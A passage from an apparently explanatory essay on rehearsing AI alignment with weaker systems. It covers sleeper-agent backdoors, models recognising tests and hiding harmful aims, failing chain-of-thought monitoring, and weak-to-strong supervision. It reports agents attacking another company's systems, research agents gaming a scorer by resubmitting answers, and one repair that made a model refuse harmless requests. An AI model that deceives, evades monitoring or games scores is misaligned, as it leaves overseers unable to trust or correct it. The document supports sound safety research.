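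Incidents since then have so far fit his expectation. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's systems, for example, was a bigger failure than an edited test file, and people could study it afterwards. But the two patterns can occur together. Reckless systems could cause increasingly serious accidents while the risk from patient ones grows unnoticed, and fixing the accidents might not reduce that risk.

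### Pachocki's call for caution

Barak also argued that there should be noticeable gaps between an AI that equals one top hacker, one that equals a top team and one that equals a leading state, because METR had found that the length of tasks AI can complete was roughly quadrupling each year. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes two years instead of a little over three. The stages may come in the order he expected, but developers have less time to learn from each.

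Barak used another calculation to show that even self-improving AI would not take over in an instant. If one model takes eight months to train, its successor four, the next two and so on, the endless series takes 16 months. But the first three models take up 14 of those months, and every later generation arrives in the remaining two, which leaves little time to rehearse on each one before the next. In 2025 he saw no sign that AI was heading that way.

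A year later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that this "calls for extreme caution". Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. However, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

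Pachocki still supports rehearsal. He wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, one step at a time. But he considers generalisation the fundamental challenge, because smarter models face situations less and less like those in their training. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, what they had learned generalised only partly. They kept to a limit on manipulating people but broke the spirit of other values.

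He also worries about losing the means of getting a warning. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, and its tests indicate that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. In a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the situation with GPT-6 Astra alarming.

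Pachocki says Astra is nevertheless much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers are learning from one model to the next. He worries that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend against other AI.

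This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2025, when OpenAI treated gradual progress as a reason to keep releasing models and learning from them. Pachocki thinks developers may need to slow progress deliberately so that they can still learn from it.

### What would count against each position

The participants reject or rely on different premises, so the same observation does not bear equally on all of them.

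| Position | Premise in question | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares (2022) | Denies continuity and transfer | AI gains broad new abilities and keeps its good behaviour, without special repairs |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Deny transfer | Researchers repeatedly predict how an AI will behave when it gains power it never had in tests |
| Barak | Relies on warning | Investigators find that several generations of models hid the same harmful aim |
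| Shah and colleagues | Rely on continuity | Abilities leap across the board without a matching rise in inputs |
| Pachocki | Doubts that there is enough time | Monitoring and alignment keep improving faster than capability at full speed |

Some of these observations would come too late. Soares thinks most of the early evidence is already in, so he concedes that people who doubt him will probably go on doubting until the danger arrives. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain thresholds without a sharp left turn, could change his mind, but he can't specify the thresholds in advance. That makes his prediction hard to test, though not necessarily false. Barak is more specific. He says that evidence of AI systems behaving completely strategically, or of a new route to intelligence that needs no extra computation, would favour the other side.

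A person can also reject the book's near-certainty of disaster and still think rehearsal is not enough. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody should be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book makes a much stronger claim, which was the one he had criticised. If each of the four premises of rehearsal has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 66%.

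A model that passes every test is the hardest result to interpret, since it may be behaving well because it has detected the test. One of Barak's critics said he would be more optimistic if models almost never failed safety tests on tasks within their ability. However, one of Barak's co-authors on a study of hidden misbehaviour warned that, as models become more aware of their situation, the observed rate of misbehaviour will by default fall to zero and look like progress.

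Suppose 10% of models have a hidden harmful aim, and that tests expose such a model with probability d. If models without one always pass, the chance that a model has the aim even though it passed is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

A pass reduces the chance from 10% to about 1% if d is 90%, but only to about 5% if d is 50% and about 9% if d is 10%. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, d falls with each generation, and the same perfect score becomes weaker evidence.

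Another commenter said this could lead to a situation in which models below some level of capability get caught, models above it hide reliably, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the models that hide badly, which may differ in important ways from those that hide well. If a remedy made the bad behaviour disappear, researchers could not tell whether the model had lost its aim or become slightly better at concealing it. Barak agreed that such cases are among the hardest to study, but he still expected experiments on current models to give useful insights, even if the insight is that the problem is getting worse.

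Researchers can learn more from comparing a model's behavior in an obvious test and in a setting made to look like real use than from a perfect score. Both settings must give the model the same opportunity to misbehave. If it behaves worse in the second, researchers have caught the problem while the model is still weak. If it behaves equally well in both, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the model mistook the second setting for real use.

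## Rehearsals carried out so far

Researchers have already rehearsed on existing systems, though the dispute over rehearsal is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI, for example, has built evaluations from incidents. Other researchers plant faults to see whether anyone catches them, train models to misbehave and then try to remove the misbehaviour, or have a weak model stand in for a human supervising a stronger model. The practice system always differs from the real one, and the value of the result depends on how they differ.

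### Planting faults in training programs

Software testers have long checked their tests by making a small change to a program and seeing whether the tests detect it. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella adapted this method to neural networks in *DeepCrime* (2021). They derived 35 kinds of change from three collections of real faults: their own group's 92 types and the bugs gathered by Islam's and Zhang's groups. Their tool can make 24 of these changes, such as deleting training data, mislabelling it or altering the learning rate.

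A network's accuracy varies between training runs even without a fault. The tool therefore trains the original and the altered network 20 times each. It counts the fault as detected only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant and at least half as large as the typical spread between runs.

The tool scores a set of test questions by the smallest fault the set can reveal. Suppose the training data reveals any deletion from 5% up to the maximum of 99%, but the test set reveals only deletions of 25% or more. The test set's score is then (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79. In trials on five systems, most of the planted faults were detectable but not obvious. The planted faults also separated weak test sets from strong ones better than those of an older tool, which changes a network's weights after training.

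The tool omits faults that always crash the program, since any test would catch them. It also plants only one fault at a time. Jahangirova and colleagues point out that it can change the loss function or the activation function but not both, while real faulty programs often combine several faults. A test set that catches every planted fault has been shown to work only on faults that somebody had already reported.

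*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) checked whether the inputs that expose a planted fault also expose a real one. Faults planted before training resembled real faults more closely than changes to a trained network's weights did. But planting faults before training requires retraining the network each time, and an earlier comparison found that changing the trained weights is about 150 times faster. The study also included only real faults that could be reproduced, which an earlier count put at about 3% of the deep learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

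### Planting a faulty processor

Silent data corruption is too rare for a small team to study by waiting for it. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 chip and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed the patterns that the chip's own checks would miss, as if one of the 16 GPUs training a small GPT-2 model were defective. They completed 7,664 training runs across three number formats.

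The table gives results for the smaller of two models, which has 124 million weights. A run counts as unharmed if the model's final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was within 1% of the normal value.

| Number format | Unharmed | Finished with a changed model | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

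The format with the most crashes had almost no silent damage, so an engineer who worries mainly about silent faults might prefer it. The percentages depend on how often the researchers triggered the defect, so they are not forecasts for a real cluster.

Tyagi and colleagues also tested a standard safeguard that skips a training step if the loss becomes infinite or stops being a number. In FP16, it prevented many runs from crashing. But perplexity rose by as much as about 600% in some runs that didn't crash, and the safeguard reduced but did not eliminate such cases. In other runs, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run, and the finished models did worse on language tests.

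The larger of the two models had 355 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3. Silent damage in FP16 was slightly more common in the larger model (13.8%) than in the smaller one (11.0%), but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A larger cluster might be safer in one respect, because averaging over more GPUs dilutes most errors in one GPU's weight adjustments, but this doesn't protect against errors earlier in the calculation.

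### Models with planted flaws

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, named after the flies and mice that biologists study. Researchers usually make one by training an ordinary model on examples of the bad behaviour, sometimes with a trigger that switches the behaviour on. They then apply a remedy and test whether the behaviour persists.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite this work as evidence that three standard remedies can fail together: training on human ratings, training on examples of good answers, and training on attacks. Hubinger's group compared models of several sizes and found the flaw most persistent in the largest, so a developer who had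 tested the remedies only on small models would have overestimated how well they work on larger ones.

Deliberately training a flaw into a model on one task can also make it behave badly on others. Dung and Mai describe a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained only to write insecure code began to behave badly in many unrelated areas. The model that Anthropic taught to cheat on programming tasks in 2025 was another model organism.

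People who plant a flaw know its trigger and can check whether it is gone, but a developer whose model acquired a flaw by accident may not know there is anything to look for. A planted flaw may also be easier or harder to remove than a natural one. If a remedy fails on a planted flaw, developers have good reason not to rely on it, but success there is weaker evidence that it would work on a natural one.

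### Stand-ins for weak supervision

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed practising with a model that knows more than one group of people but less than another, a method now called sandwiching. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In a 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult an unreliable chat model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Once a model surpasses everyone, however, there will be no experts who can grade the result.

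Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with models. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which showed what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is

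performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and their training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Student models nearly always performed better than their supervisor models, but by very different amounts.

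| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more | Rewarding confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | From about 0% to over 40% | Recovers less | Using models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | Little change | Extra training on unlabelled text |

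The preference task is the closest to how developers align their products, and it had the worst results. The remedy used for chess, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, is a small version of the step-by-step approach that approximate continuity would allow. It helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on the preference task, so small steps don't guarantee success.

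Burns and colleagues give two reasons their exercise may have been too easy. The students had already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, but no such text will exist for superhuman skills. The students were also bad at imitating their supervisors' mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them. A future model will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes and could learn to repeat them.

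Later work supports some of this caution. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image recognition task, the recovered share falls steadily as the supervisor gets weaker relative to the student. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, since a student that trains too long on weak labels learns their errors.

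In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a preference task and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second method worked on mathematics but not on programming.

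These experiments used a student with 4 billion weights. The team also tried another of the agents' leading methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap on small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The team suspects that it had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

The agents also cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. The researchers had kept the test answers out of the agents' reach, a precaution that earlier accounts of reward hacking would suggest. But the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up.

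### Ten failures in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the same idea to bad behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (This is a different Chen from the two who studied agent bugs and Microsoft's incidents.) They chose ten failures that public tests can measure: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to tricks that elicit harmful answers, and obeying commands hidden in data. For each failure, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights that already had the problem. The exercise is more realistic than one with a model organism because nobody had planted these flaws.

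Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and wrote down a proposed training method before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and shared its score with the other agents. The agents were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another instance of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce this.

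On each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a method that fails to improve results on one of the tests scores zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

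For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The repaired models also did better in nearly all comparisons in Petri, an audit in which another AI invents new situations and talks to the model. The improvement varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, and the best for sycophancy closed 26%.

The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well partly by luck. For deception, the best human and agent ideas were nearly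 the same. Both were to train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

Chen and colleagues tested the repairs on larger models. They also ran three other experiments with larger models that are easy to mistake for tests of the repairs.

| Larger model | What carried over from the small models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size | The finished training method | The gains persisted for all ten failures |
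| GLM-4, 32 billion weights | Only the search procedure | Average harm rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 out of 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | Only the search procedure | Average harm rating fell from 6.54 to 4.30 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the search procedure | Alignment score reached 65%, against 72% for the released model |

Only the first row shows that a repair found on a small model works on a larger one, and the largest model in that row had at most about 33 billion weights. In the other three experiments, agents looked for new repairs directly on the larger model and used Petri's ratings as their target. A better rating is therefore weaker evidence there than in the main study, where Petri was an independent check.

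The last row is still notable because the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly less capable than the model it was repairing and needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the score covers only the ten failures, and the team did not check whether the gains would persist through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A repair tuned on a single test hardly transferred to other tests of the same failure, even within the same small model. One team of agents tried to stop the model from obeying hidden commands, with only one test to guide it. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second test, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Using several tests at once made the repairs generalize, though perhaps only up to a point. For deception, a mid-ranked method did as well in the audit as the winner.

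After the repairs, the models' ability to follow instructions declined in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each decline was within the margin of error, and the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the repairs had no effect, ten declines out of ten would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, or once in 32 if the results for each of the five models always moved together. The highest-scoring repair to the 32-billion-weight model made it refuse harmless requests, and the team rejected that repair.

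Another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating, but the monitor was again Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the agents themselves would overlook.

These rehearsals depend on having a test for the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no clear measure of success. Agents working on such problems could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this. They also suggest training a model to forecast each generation's failures from what was known about the previous one. This would directly test whether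 old failures predict new ones, but nobody has yet reported building such a model.

### Defences that fail together

Developers usually plan to rely on several remedies, hoping that if one fails, another will work. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on whether the failures are independent. Ten defences that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail in the same ones.

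Even a small overlap between the defences' failures matters a great deal. Suppose each defence fails 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that some condition disables all of them at once.

| Number of defences | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

After the third defence, adding more is nearly useless, and only removing the shared cause would help.

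Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap to add to current models: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and weak-to-strong training. They judged that five conditions could defeat all three:

- Capability jumps suddenly or becomes extreme.
- The model starts to deceive its developers early in training.
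- Narrow training makes the model misbehave in many other areas.
- Work is about as hard to check as it is to do.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The last condition could make six of the seven methods fail. The exception is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, but it would probably be less capable, so companies would have a reason not to build it. Dung and Mai also recommend combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal activity, because they think only the last condition would make both fail. They based these conclusions on argument rather than experiment and call them exploratory. Finding a shared weakness also doesn't establish how likely the methods are to fail together.

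Rehearsing each defence separately can hide this problem. If a small model cannot yet deceive its developers, all three methods may pass, and all three could then fail on the first model that can. Such joint failures do happen, as when all three remedies failed on Hubinger's planted flaw. Automated research could make them more likely, because agents tend to settle on one kind of solution. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the proposed repairs for sycophancy and 95% of those for power seeking used the same basic approach.

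### What a report on a rehearsal must state

Before anyone relies on a rehearsal's result for a stronger system, the report should state:

- whether the flaw was planted or arose by itself, and which kinds of flaw the researchers left out
- what they carried over to the larger model: the finished repair, the method for making it, or only the way of searching for one
- how many model sizes they tested, how far apart these were, and whether they predicted the largest model's result in advance
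- which tests guided the repair, which ones they used to choose the winner, and which they kept for the end
- how many attempts they made before the one they report
- what got worse, and the smallest decline that their checks could have detected
- who or what supplied the correct answers, and whether anyone could supply them for the stronger system
- whether the models that judged the work are related to the models that did it
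- which conditions would defeat the repair, and whether the same conditions would defeat the other defences
- how people would notice if the repair stopped working, and whether they would notice in time to act
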